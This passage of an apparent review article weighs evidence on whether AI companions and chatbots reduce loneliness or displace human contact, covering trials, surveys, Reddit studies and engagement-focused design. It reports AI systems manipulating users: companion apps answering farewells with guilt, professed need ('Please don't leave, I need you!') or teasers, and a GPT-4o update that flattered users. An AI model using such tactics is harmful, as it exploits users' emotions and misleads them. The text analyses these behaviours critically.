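In those two trials, adding personal conversations with AI made people lonelier and left them with less company, and taking AI away did the reverse. Either result would be easier to dismiss alone. People in the French trial may have felt worse because they had to talk about their troubles, but that cannot explain why people who used AI mostly for practical purposes felt less lonely without it. Americans who were paid to give up AI may have expected to benefit, but people asked to try something in a study usually expect it to help, and the French participants got worse. Still, the results may agree partly by coincidence, because AI probably displaced human company in different ways in the two trials.

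The trials also differ in size, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are. Guingrich and Graziano's trial would usually have missed an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation, like the one in Zhao and colleagues' trial, and Li and colleagues' trial quite possibly would have too. Their null results are therefore compatible with either a small harm or a small benefit from chatbots.

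Participants in the trials also differed in what they could do instead of talking to a chatbot. First-year students live among hundreds of possible friends, so an hour with a chatbot may displace more human contact for them than for a housebound widow. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on Li and colleagues' study, thinks AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. Osmonbekov writes that nearly 1,000 older adults in a New York pilot programme talked to a chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. But her article mentions no control group, and people who join such a programme when they are loneliest will often feel better later anyway. None of the five trials set out to recruit people with little human contact, who would benefit most if a chatbot were a good substitute and perhaps suffer most if it were not.

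Finally, the trials measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt just before and just after a conversation, while Li and colleagues used a questionnaire about loneliness in general on the day after two weeks of conversations. A chatbot that cheers people up for an hour would do well on the first measure but might make no difference to the second. Guingrich and Graziano asked people how satisfied they were with their relationships, but did not count how often they saw anyone. They would not have detected that a Replika user had stopped going to choir practice if she did not miss it.

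## Surveys and records: chatbot users followed over months

The longest of the trials lasted five weeks, but if chatbots displace friendships slowly, the loss might take a year or more to show. Researchers cannot easily control how much people use a chatbot for that long, so several teams have instead followed people who chose how much to use one. Their results describe ordinary use better than a trial can, but lonely people may choose to use chatbots more, so the researchers have to work out whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

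### Does loneliness or chatbot use come first?

The best attempt so far is by Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, who surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey. Of these, 979 answered all four and 466 answered three. Each time, people reported how emotionally isolated they had felt and how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for company or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in any one period.

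Comparing users with non-users would say little about cause, because the two groups differ in temperament, health and much else. Researchers who have several surveys from the same people can compare each person with her own average instead. Suppose one woman gives these answers:

| Survey | Social chats a week | Isolation, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

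She averages three chats a week and an isolation score of 5. In the second survey she chats more than she usually does, and in the third she feels more isolated than usual. If this order is common among many people, chatbot use probably contributes to isolation. If people more often feel isolated first and chat more four months later, isolation probably drives the use, though both effects can occur together.

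The comparison rules out anything about the woman that stays the same, such as shyness or a long-standing illness, but not changes such as losing a job, which could affect both her chatbot use and her friendships. Folk and Dunn therefore asked about major events, such as moving house, a break-up or the birth of a child. According to Hedrih, people did not use chatbots more after such events, which makes this explanation less likely. But a list of events would not include a gradually failing friendship or worsening depression.

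Folk and Dunn used two measures of loneliness, the single question about emotional isolation and a broader measure of social connection, and the results differed:

| Measure | Did it predict later chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation | Yes, isolated people used chatbots more | Yes, people felt more isolated after using them more |
| Social connection | Yes, less connected people used chatbots more | No significant change |

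Lonely people seem to turn to chatbots, whichever measure one uses, but the evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier depends on one question.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains this by saying that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves. A few more conversations with a chatbot might change how cut off someone has felt in recent months without changing their view of whether they have people to rely on. This is plausible, because small effects are hard to detect on a measure that hardly changes over four months.

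The finding on the single question may also be due to chance, since Folk and Dunn had two measures and two directions to test. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Answers to one question contain more random error than answers to several, but random error usually hides a link, so it does not explain why the link appeared only on the single question. Their abstract does not give the size of either effect, and with this many people a very small effect can be statistically significant.

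Folk and Dunn suspect that easy conversations with AI replace more rewarding ones with people. Their two measures cannot confirm this because they cover how people feel about their relationships, not how much time they spend with other people.

### A year with Character.AI

A Stanford team has studied contact more directly, in two surveys of Character.AI users. In the first, 1,131 users answered once, and 244 of them also donated their chat transcripts, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

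Just under 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, but slightly over half described their chatbots with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner", and more than 80% of the donated chat transcripts revolved around emotional and social support. The people who donated chats may not be typical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that surveys asking why people use chatbots miss a lot of companionship.

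People who used Character.AI more intensively had higher well-being, but this may partly reflect how the researchers measured intensity. Their measure included whether people felt proud of using the service or found it meaningful, and people who are content with life may answer such questions more positively. Among people with few friends or relatives they could talk to about personal matters, more intensive use went with lower well-being, most strongly when companionship was their main reason for using the service.

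People who confided more in their chatbots had lower well-being, although confiding in other people usually goes with higher well-being. The Stanford researchers suggest this is because chatbots cannot confide in return and may respond badly to emotional disclosures. But the sensitive topics they counted included emotional distress, drug use and suicidal thoughts. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts was already unwell, so reverse causation could explain much of this result.

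In the second study, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users, then surveyed 439 of them again an average of 362 days later. They measured three kinds of engagement: how much the chatbots were part of everyday life (intensity), how much people used them as companions, and how much people confided in them. Their measure of well-being combined answers about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, belonging and support.

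People who used Character.AI intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it a year later, and they used it more for companionship and confided in it more. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described them partly as companions rose from 173 to 217. Many people therefore seem to start using chatbots as companions without having set out to.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether engagement lowers well-being by reducing the time people spend with others in person. They multiplied two associations:

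1. Each standard deviation of extra engagement went with 0.14 to 0.17 of a standard deviation less time with people.
2. Each standard deviation of extra time with people went with 0.14 to 0.15 of a standard deviation higher well-being.

For intensity, this gives −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02. A person whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this route. On the life satisfaction question, where answers typically differed from the average by about 1.7 points, that is about 0.03 of a point.

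By Zhang and colleagues' figures, lower in-person contact accounts for between a quarter and a third of the link between chatbot use and low well-being, although they write in the abstract that it "mainly explained" the link. After they accounted for in-person time, an association of −0.05 or −0.06 remained, two or three times as large as the part that ran through contact. This remainder was not statistically significant, which is presumably why they discounted it, but it is still their best estimate of the association that contact doesn't explain.

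A more basic problem is that Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person time only in the second survey, together with the engagement and well-being they compared it with. The figures would look the same if people with fewer friends around them talked to chatbots more, or if unhappy people stayed at home. The researchers adjusted for well-being a year earlier when they predicted later well-being, but not directly when they predicted in-person time, so people who were already unhappy may have both withdrawn from others and used chatbots more.

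The study's results over time are less worrying. Once the researchers accounted for people's earlier well-being and current use, use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. Earlier use was linked to lower well-being only through its link with current use.

Nearly half the participants had also used Character.AI for more than a year before the first survey. If using it had led them to lose friends in the early months, the study would have started too late to record it.

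About 63% of the original participants did not take part again, mainly for a fairly harmless reason. About 60% of the original sample were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them, and could not be contacted. But those who returned used chatbots less intensively, were less happy at the start and were more often single. The researchers corrected for the differences they had measured, and their results held when they left out the 108 people who had given up chatbots.

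Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, and the sense of belonging was also lower. This can't be attributed to Character.AI, because unhappier people were more likely to return for the second survey and there was no group of non-users for comparison. People were already talking to one another less before these chatbots existed. The number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, according to an analysis of recordings from 22 studies described by the Association for Psychological Science.

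Folk and Dunn's design is better for telling cause from effect, but Zhang and colleagues asked the better question about contact. A study that asked about in-person time at every survey would have both strengths. The best evidence that chatbots reduce contact with people still comes from the trials.

Surveys of chatbot users also leave out the people those users might otherwise have spent time with. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns from her friends to a chatbot, her friends lose company too. If she stops going to a weekly dinner with three other people, those three see less of her, even if they have never used a chatbot.

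### What Replika users write on Reddit

Researchers who study public posts don't have to ask people how they feel, and can look back to before those people used a chatbot. For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched a Replika forum on Reddit, a website of discussion forums, for people who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep", and found 3,451. They then collected everything these people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum.

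The study compared Replika users with people who posted about Amazon's and Google's voice assistants, and with people who posted about films or cute animals. It matched users who had looked similar beforehand, then compared how much each group had changed. For example, if the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 4% to 7% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% among similar people, the estimated effect of Replika would be the difference between the two rises, or two percentage points.

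After joining the forums, Replika users wrote more about other people and emotions than the comparison groups did, and their posts became easier to read. They also used more language suggesting grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

This method removes differences that were there all along and changes that affected everyone on Reddit. It fails if something else happened to Replika users around the time they joined, which was often the case. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, participants interviewed for the study often said they had turned to AI companions after a bereavement or a break-up, or when they were lonely. A man whose wife has just died will write more about grief and loneliness over the next year whether or not he downloads Replika. The rise in grief makes this explanation hard to dismiss, because bereavement is a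 far more obvious cause of grief than talking to a chatbot.

The announcement from HIIT, a Finnish research institute, describes the same study, with the same title, method and lead researchers. But it mentions nearly 2,000 Reddit users and 18 interviews, whereas the 2025 preprint has 3,451 and 15, so the researchers evidently revised the work before presenting it in 2026. One of them, Talayeh Aledavood, says in the announcement that AI companions make human relationships seem more demanding and that "over time, people stop reaching out", which would be displacement. But Reddit posts cannot show whether someone has stopped phoning friends, so the support for this claim must come mostly from the interviews, and interviews with 18 people who use AI companions cannot show how common it is.

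### What company records can add

Companies can see what people type to chatbots, on a much larger scale than surveys can. Alongside the four-week ChatGPT trial, Phang and colleagues analysed OpenAI's usage records and surveyed 4,076 users. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that the records covered nearly 40 million interactions. The researchers found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence.

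If emotional use is this concentrated, an average over all users is a poor measure of the effects on the people most at risk. Severe harm to one user in a hundred would barely change the average. That could partly explain why trials of ordinary ChatGPT users find such small effects.

OpenAI's records do not show what users do after they close ChatGPT, and a single survey cannot establish whether heavy use leads to dependence or dependence leads to heavy use. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* adds that OpenAI has not tuned ChatGPT to be emotionally supportive, so products built for companionship might affect people differently. The research also excluded people under 18.

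### Evidence that companions help

Not all surveys link chatbot use to greater loneliness. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. These users scored about 1.2 points lower than the others on a three-question version of the UCLA loneliness scale, which researchers usually score from 3 to 9. This large difference remained after the researchers adjusted for health, household and familiarity with technology.

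If lonely people are more likely to turn to chatbots, reverse causation would hide part of the benefit, and the true figure would be larger than 1.2 points. But the 60-year-olds who try a new technology for company may also be unusually curious and outgoing, which could make the benefit look larger than it is. The sample was not random either, and Chen and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

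They also asked users how much they depended on AI emotionally, for example whether they were upset when it was unavailable. Those who depended on it more were lonelier, even among people who used it equally often. Perhaps moderate use eases loneliness and dependence worsens it, or perhaps the loneliest users come to depend on AI most.

*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* cites a similar result from a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months. Participants in both studies were well past the age when people make new friends through school or work.

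Some users apparently get a feeling of belonging from a chatbot. ResponseSource's *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem* describes a study from Durham University and two other British universities. The study combined one set of interviews or similar material with four quantitative studies, covering 1,447 people in Britain and the United States. People who found their AI companion attentive, non-judgemental and responsive felt more accepted and valued, thought better of themselves and were less lonely.

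The headline of this press release is too strong, because the text below it describes associations between how people see their companion and how they feel. A person who already feels accepted may be quicker to see a chatbot, or anyone else, as attentive. Nor can comparing users who like their companion with users who don't show whether either group would be better off without one. The researchers recommend companions only as temporary help, for instance after a move, and warn that some users may come to prefer chatbots to people.

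There is less evidence that chatbots increase contact with people. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that some had gained social confidence, while others were at risk of becoming more isolated. The amount of chatbot use did not directly predict loneliness once the researchers accounted for personality, social network size and problematic use. But heavy use may lead to problematic use. If so, accounting for problematic use hides part of the effect of heavy use, much as smoking would look safer if one compared only people with equally damaged lungs.

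Dunn has better evidence that practice with a chatbot can lead to a conversation with another person, though only one. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, she and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something unrelated. This supports the idea that a chatbot can give a hesitant person the confidence to approach someone. The experiment did not address whether people who prepare this way have more company a year later.

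### Are isolated people harmed more?

Findings on isolated people from the Stanford and Guangzhou surveys seem to conflict. In the Stanford survey of Character.AI users, intensive use was associated with lower well-being among those who had few people to confide in. In Guangzhou, chatbot users were less lonely than non-users, and the gap was larger among people with weaker human ties. It was 1.6 points at the lower quartile of connectedness and 0.7 at the upper quartile.

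The studies disagree partly because they compared different groups. The Stanford team studied only users and compared heavy users with light ones, while Chen and colleagues compared users with non-users. A little AI company could help an isolated person even if a lot harmed her. Well-connected people in Guangzhou were also less lonely to begin with, so chatbots could hardly have made as much difference to them. And an isolated 25-year-old who spends her evenings on Character.AI might otherwise be meeting people, whereas an 80-year-old widower might otherwise be alone.

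Zhang Qiyang and colleagues at three institutions in Singapore argue that AI companions could widen the gap between people who already have company, who benefit, and isolated people, who bear most of the harm. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) summarises their paper, *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*. They expect people with strong families and friendships to use companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a hard conversation or cope with stress until a friend is free. People without such ties are more likely to use them as a substitute. They would then lose practice with other people, their social skills would decline, and human company would become even harder to find.

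Early research on the internet offers a precedent. In 1998, a team led by the psychologist Robert Kraut reported that new internet users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. These effects had mostly faded when the team followed up with the same households. But in a second sample, according to SmarterArticles, extraverts and people with plenty of support did better the more they used the internet, while introverts and people with little support did worse. Kraut also co-wrote both Character.AI studies.

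The first step of the Singapore argument has reasonable support. Folk and Dunn found that people use chatbots more after feeling isolated or poorly connected. Character.AI users with small social networks were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using it. Gault reports that in Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier, and those with online-only friends were more likely to use it that way.

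But most young people who use AI for company also have friends. In the same survey, about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% had used AI as a companion. Even if all of the roughly 7% without such a friendship had used AI as a companion, they would make up about a fifth of companion users. So the people Zhang Qiyang and colleagues worry about most are probably a minority of users, at least among the young.

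The later steps have much less support. An isolated person has little human company for a chatbot to replace. A man whose only regular company is a Tuesday chess club could lose only that weekly meeting, while a woman who goes out with friends every evening could lose several evenings a week. He would still be worse off if he lost the club, because on Baumeister and Leary's account the first few relationships matter most. If he had no club to begin with, a chatbot could only reduce his chances of finding one.

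No one has shown that people's social skills decline when they talk to chatbots. Dunn's experiment suggests that a chatbot can help people use the skills they have. Zhang Qiyang and colleagues offer their argument as a framework for existing evidence and do not claim to have shown what causes what.

Some isolated users may also gain a great deal. SmarterArticles reports that in a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% were lonely, and 30 said without being asked that it had stopped them thinking about suicide. They could be mistaken about what helped them, and the survey could not reach anyone for whom Replika had failed. But if even a few of them are right, companions do not always leave isolated people worse off.

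To find out whether AI companions widen the gap in human company between isolated and well-connected people, researchers would need to track how much company both groups have, beginning before they use a chatbot. In a single survey, isolated heavy users may look worse off simply because they had less company and more troubles before they started. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and Fang told AI Frontiers that a follow-up to the ChatGPT trial could select such people in advance.

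## Audits and experiments on design for engagement

The people in those trials and surveys used chatbots that companies had tuned, sometimes to keep users talking for as long as possible. A different design might displace more human contact, or less. Experimenters can test this by giving people versions of a chatbot that differ in one respect, and auditors can check how products on sale respond to users.

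### How a chatbot comes to hold attention

Developers can make a chatbot hard to leave by trying many replies, or many versions, and keeping whichever ones hold people longest.

Chai, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, has published its method. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe it as follows:

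1. They started from a version of GPT-J, a freely available language model, that had been through extra training on novels. Training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland.
2. They trained a second model on records of users' conversations to predict whether a user would answer a given reply.
3. Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted several replies, and the app showed the one with the highest prediction.

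To train the second model without paying people to judge replies, the researchers counted a reply as good if the user answered it. If a user receives ten replies and then goes happily to bed, the first nine count as good and the last, perhaps a kind "good night", counts as bad. The researchers also tried star ratings and users' requests for a different reply as signals of quality.

In live tests, the second model made conversations up to 70% longer. It also raised the share of new users who kept coming back by more than 30%, which would take a share of 10% to more than 13%. The gains grew with the amount of data, which favours companies that already have many users.

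Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer when they find a chatbot's replies captivating. That is often true, but a long conversation or a return visit doesn't show whether the user felt less lonely afterwards or cancelled a dinner to keep talking.

Training on users' ratings has a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one failure in unusual detail. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For an update to GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT, it added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

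Some expert testers thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It relied instead on the reaction of a small number of users who had tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". For example, a man who asks whether he is right to stop speaking to his brother may well press thumbs-up if the chatbot agrees, but nobody asks him a year later whether the advice was good.

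OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own mistake, so its account is good evidence that a worse chatbot can do well in a company's tests. But the account concerns approval rather than engagement, and it gives no figures for how long people talked to the flattering version.

A few months later, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not judge success by time spent or clicks. It does look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are also a form of engagement, though probably a better target than time spent.

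A company's source of income affects which kind of engagement it wants. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*). If an app shows advertisements, every extra minute of use is another chance to show one. A flat subscription brings in the same amount whether someone talks for ten hours a month or a hundred, and the hundred hours cost the company more in computing. A company that relies on subscriptions should therefore care less about minutes than about whether people keep paying.

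### Five levels of relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues tested one feature of design for engagement by varying how much a chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, talked about itself and expressed interest in the user's life.

The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations to make its replies more relationship-seeking, or subtracted to make them less so. They used five settings from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Instructing the chatbot to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can often talk a chatbot out of such instructions. When simulated users asked the steered model to act differently, its manner hardly changed.

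The two trials included 3,534 British adults in total. In the first, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the second, 1,506 people talked to it in a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. In both trials, the researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or did not.

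The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones in the four-week trial. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| User felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| User was sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| User expects to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

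Kirk and colleagues found that people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The gap narrowed because ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points per session.

People found the chatbot most appealing, and became most attached to it, when its relationship-seeking was set to about +0.5. At +1, it put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about +0.3, so ordinary assistants were already approaching the level people found most appealing.

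While warm chatbots lost some of their appeal, people became sadder about the conversations ending. Their sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with warm chatbots. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between "liking" and "wanting", which researchers also study in addiction.

The rise in sadness is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because most of it came in the last week. Each Friday, the researchers asked people how far they agreed that they were sad that the week's conversations were finished. For the first three weeks, people knew they would talk to the chatbot again after the weekend, but on the fourth Friday there were no more conversations to come. They may have become sadder because they were about to lose the chatbot, not because they had been growing more attached to it all month. The difference between warm and cold chatbots is more convincing,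 since the conversations ended for everyone.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder about the conversations ending, which they called a sign of dependency. However, sadness rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%, so about 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. The combination was, if anything, rarer than expected by chance. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. One more person showed this pattern for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot rather than politics with a cold one.

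To test for attachment in people's behavior, the researchers told participants at the end that they would shut down the servers, and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing extra for taking the time, but 44% still said goodbye. The odds were twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials. Overall, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm chatbots than to cold ones.

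### Did warm chatbots leave people less lonely?

The warm chatbots made people feel slightly better right after a conversation, but the benefit shrank over the month. By the end, people who used the warm chatbots were no better or worse off, emotionally or socially, than people who used the cold ones.

The researchers measured loneliness with the eight-item UCLA scale and social ties with a six-item scale that covers family and friends, but they did not report a separate result for either. They combined most of the answers into one score for social health. The difference in this score favoured warm chatbots over cold ones by 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.10, which rules out all but a very small effect on the combined score.

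However, the combined score could hide displacement. If a chatbot makes a man less lonely but he also sees his friends less, the first change raises his score and the second lowers it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that chatbots may crowd out healthier activities, but they did not measure how people spent their time.

Everyone in the four-week trial used a chatbot, so the warm and cold versions could also have displaced the same amount of human company.

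The topic of conversation mattered more for emotional health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed politics were better off and those who discussed personal matters were about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that personal conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than caused harm. The French trial by Fréget and colleagues, which had a proper control group, did find harm from daily personal conversations.

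People who had talked to a warm chatbot for a month expected to seek more AI companionship, although these conversations had not measurably improved their health or social lives. A single session had no such effect a month later. These results are consistent with the argument that a chatbot can increase demand and engagement without satisfying a need.

But the researchers fixed the number of conversations, so they could not observe whether people would have talked more. People often don't do what they say they expect to do. The trial also did not compare a chatbot that relieves loneliness quickly with one that relieves it slowly, which would be needed to test the theoretical argument about satiation.

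The trial gives stronger support to a narrower claim, that companies that train on ratings of single conversations will tend to make their chatbots warmer than long-term users would choose. Warmth had an 11-point advantage after one session, nearly three times the advantage that remained after four weeks.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

A company that wants longer conversations has most to gain when someone tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues first measured how often users announce that they are leaving. Users did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% with two newer ones. They did so in more than half of very long conversations.

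The researchers then audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that tried to keep the user from leaving through emotional tactics, such as guilt or hinting that the user would miss something.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
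| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure is 37% of 1,200 farewells, but this excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The figure for all six apps is 31%. Chai had the lowest rate of the other five, so a company can train its chatbots for longer conversations without them responding this way to most goodbyes.

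Real users might get such replies less often. GPT-4o, playing the user, had been told to ask follow-up questions and keep the conversation lively, and it then left abruptly after four exchanges. A friend might also say "You're leaving already?" to someone who did that. Complaints about leaving too soon were the most common type, at about a third of the manipulative replies. Without them, roughly a quarter of replies from the five apps would still count as manipulative.

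The audit also cannot show that the companies intended this. On several of the apps, the researchers talked to popular fictional characters, some of whom may be written as possessive. A chatbot trained on novels could pick up dramatic farewells from them. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference between Flourish and the other apps to what each company wants from its app, which is plausible but hard to establish from one exception.

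To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 Americans talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. People could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read either one of these manipulative replies or a plain goodbye from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

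| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that the user will miss something | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaining that it is too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Professing need | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

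All five replies kept people in the chat longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times. That figure fits the number of messages, but the time spent rose about sixfold. The extra time was less than a minute and a half, after a 15-minute conversation.

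Many of the extra messages came from people who were still trying to leave. Among 250 people who sent at least one more message, 75% repeated that they were going and 43% replied politely, as they might to a person. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would include all of these.

Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger helped to explain why people wrote more after the other replies. Expected enjoyment did not explain either effect. A further experiment with 1,160 people again compared the hint with an ordinary goodbye. The hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but did not significantly change how much people expected to enjoy continuing. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

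This is more direct evidence than Kirk and colleagues' that engagement can grow without satisfaction, because people were free to leave and stayed longer without expecting more enjoyment. But the researchers measured only a few minutes of one day. Nobody knows whether people who meet such hints every evening stay longer, learn to ignore them or leave the app.

Grabbing the user, professing need and demanding an answer all made people more inclined to quit (last column of the table), so a company that tested these tactics long enough to see their effect on subscriptions would probably drop them. The hint kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit. Testing for retention might therefore remove the crudest manipulation and leave the most effective. However, the people who rated their intention to quit were only reading about an imaginary app, and people who are fond of their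 companion might be more forgiving.

### Chatbots that profess need

Some chatbots invite users to look after them. In the farewell experiment, the chatbot that claimed to need the user wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas argues that such messages appeal to people's urge to care for others as well as their wish for comfort. A user who leaves then gives up a source of support and also abandons someone who seems to be suffering. He suggests that adolescents may be especially susceptible, as may older people who have lost relatives or pets and so have fewer others to look after.

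On this account, chatbots could displace human relationships even if they did not satisfy the need to belong. A man who spends Sunday afternoon cheering up his chatbot instead of visiting his mother may be as lonely as before, but he now gives the chatbot some of the care he used to give her.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to companions as something in their care. De Freitas cites a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology. The only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a pet. After an update removed erotic role-play, users posted more about sadness and wanting their companion back. But they may have been mourning a source of comfort rather than someone who depended on them.

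The farewell experiment gives the idea little support. When the chatbot said it needed the user, people stayed for less time than after any other manipulative reply, and guilt did not explain why they stayed. Some users did try to comfort the chatbot, including one who told it, "You have been more than enough." Others were annoyed, and one told the chatbot that it was about to stop existing.

These people had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes, probably too short a time to feel responsible for it. De Freitas predicts that appeals to care will work better on people who are already attached, and that feeling responsible for a chatbot will help explain why some users see less of other people. Neither prediction has been tested, but researchers could test the first by repeating the farewell experiment after a month of daily conversations.

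A chatbot's claim to need its user might also benefit the user, if people are more satisfied when they give as well as receive. Such a claim would then be harder to judge than a hint about "one more thing", which offers the user nothing.

Companions that aren't romantic might also affect relationships. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums and sorted the companions people described into ten roles. Users of "soulmate" companions wrote more about emotional manipulation and strong attachment, but signs of disruption to daily life, including damage to offline relationships, were more common in posts about companions that acted as coaches or guardians. These are only associations in what people chose to post, and someone whose life is already in disarray may be more likely to look for a coach.

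### Break reminders

The simplest safeguard is to interrupt long conversations. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown the message "You've been chatting for a while — is this a good time for a break?" during long sessions, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence*. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports that OpenAI planned to keep adjusting the timing so that the reminders feel natural. China now requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

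Most people who use AI for company would rarely see a reminder that appears after two hours. The social users in *Self-Expansion Through AI* averaged about 47 minutes a day. If Fréget and colleagues are right that even a brief personal conversation each day makes people lonelier, limiting long sessions would not prevent that effect.

Reminders could still help the small minority of very heavy users, but the effect is probably modest. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by only a tenth of a standard deviation, in people who mostly used it for work. A reminder that people can dismiss should have a smaller effect. And if a reminder leads someone to say goodbye, a companion that hints at "one more thing" may keep them talking.

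### New laws

Lawmakers have started to regulate how chatbots treat their users. New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It builds on an earlier state law on AI companions, in force since November 2025 according to AlgeriaTech. The text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve features that companies may not offer to people under 18. Several of them concern engagement or displacement:

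- claiming to be human, to be alive or to feel human emotions
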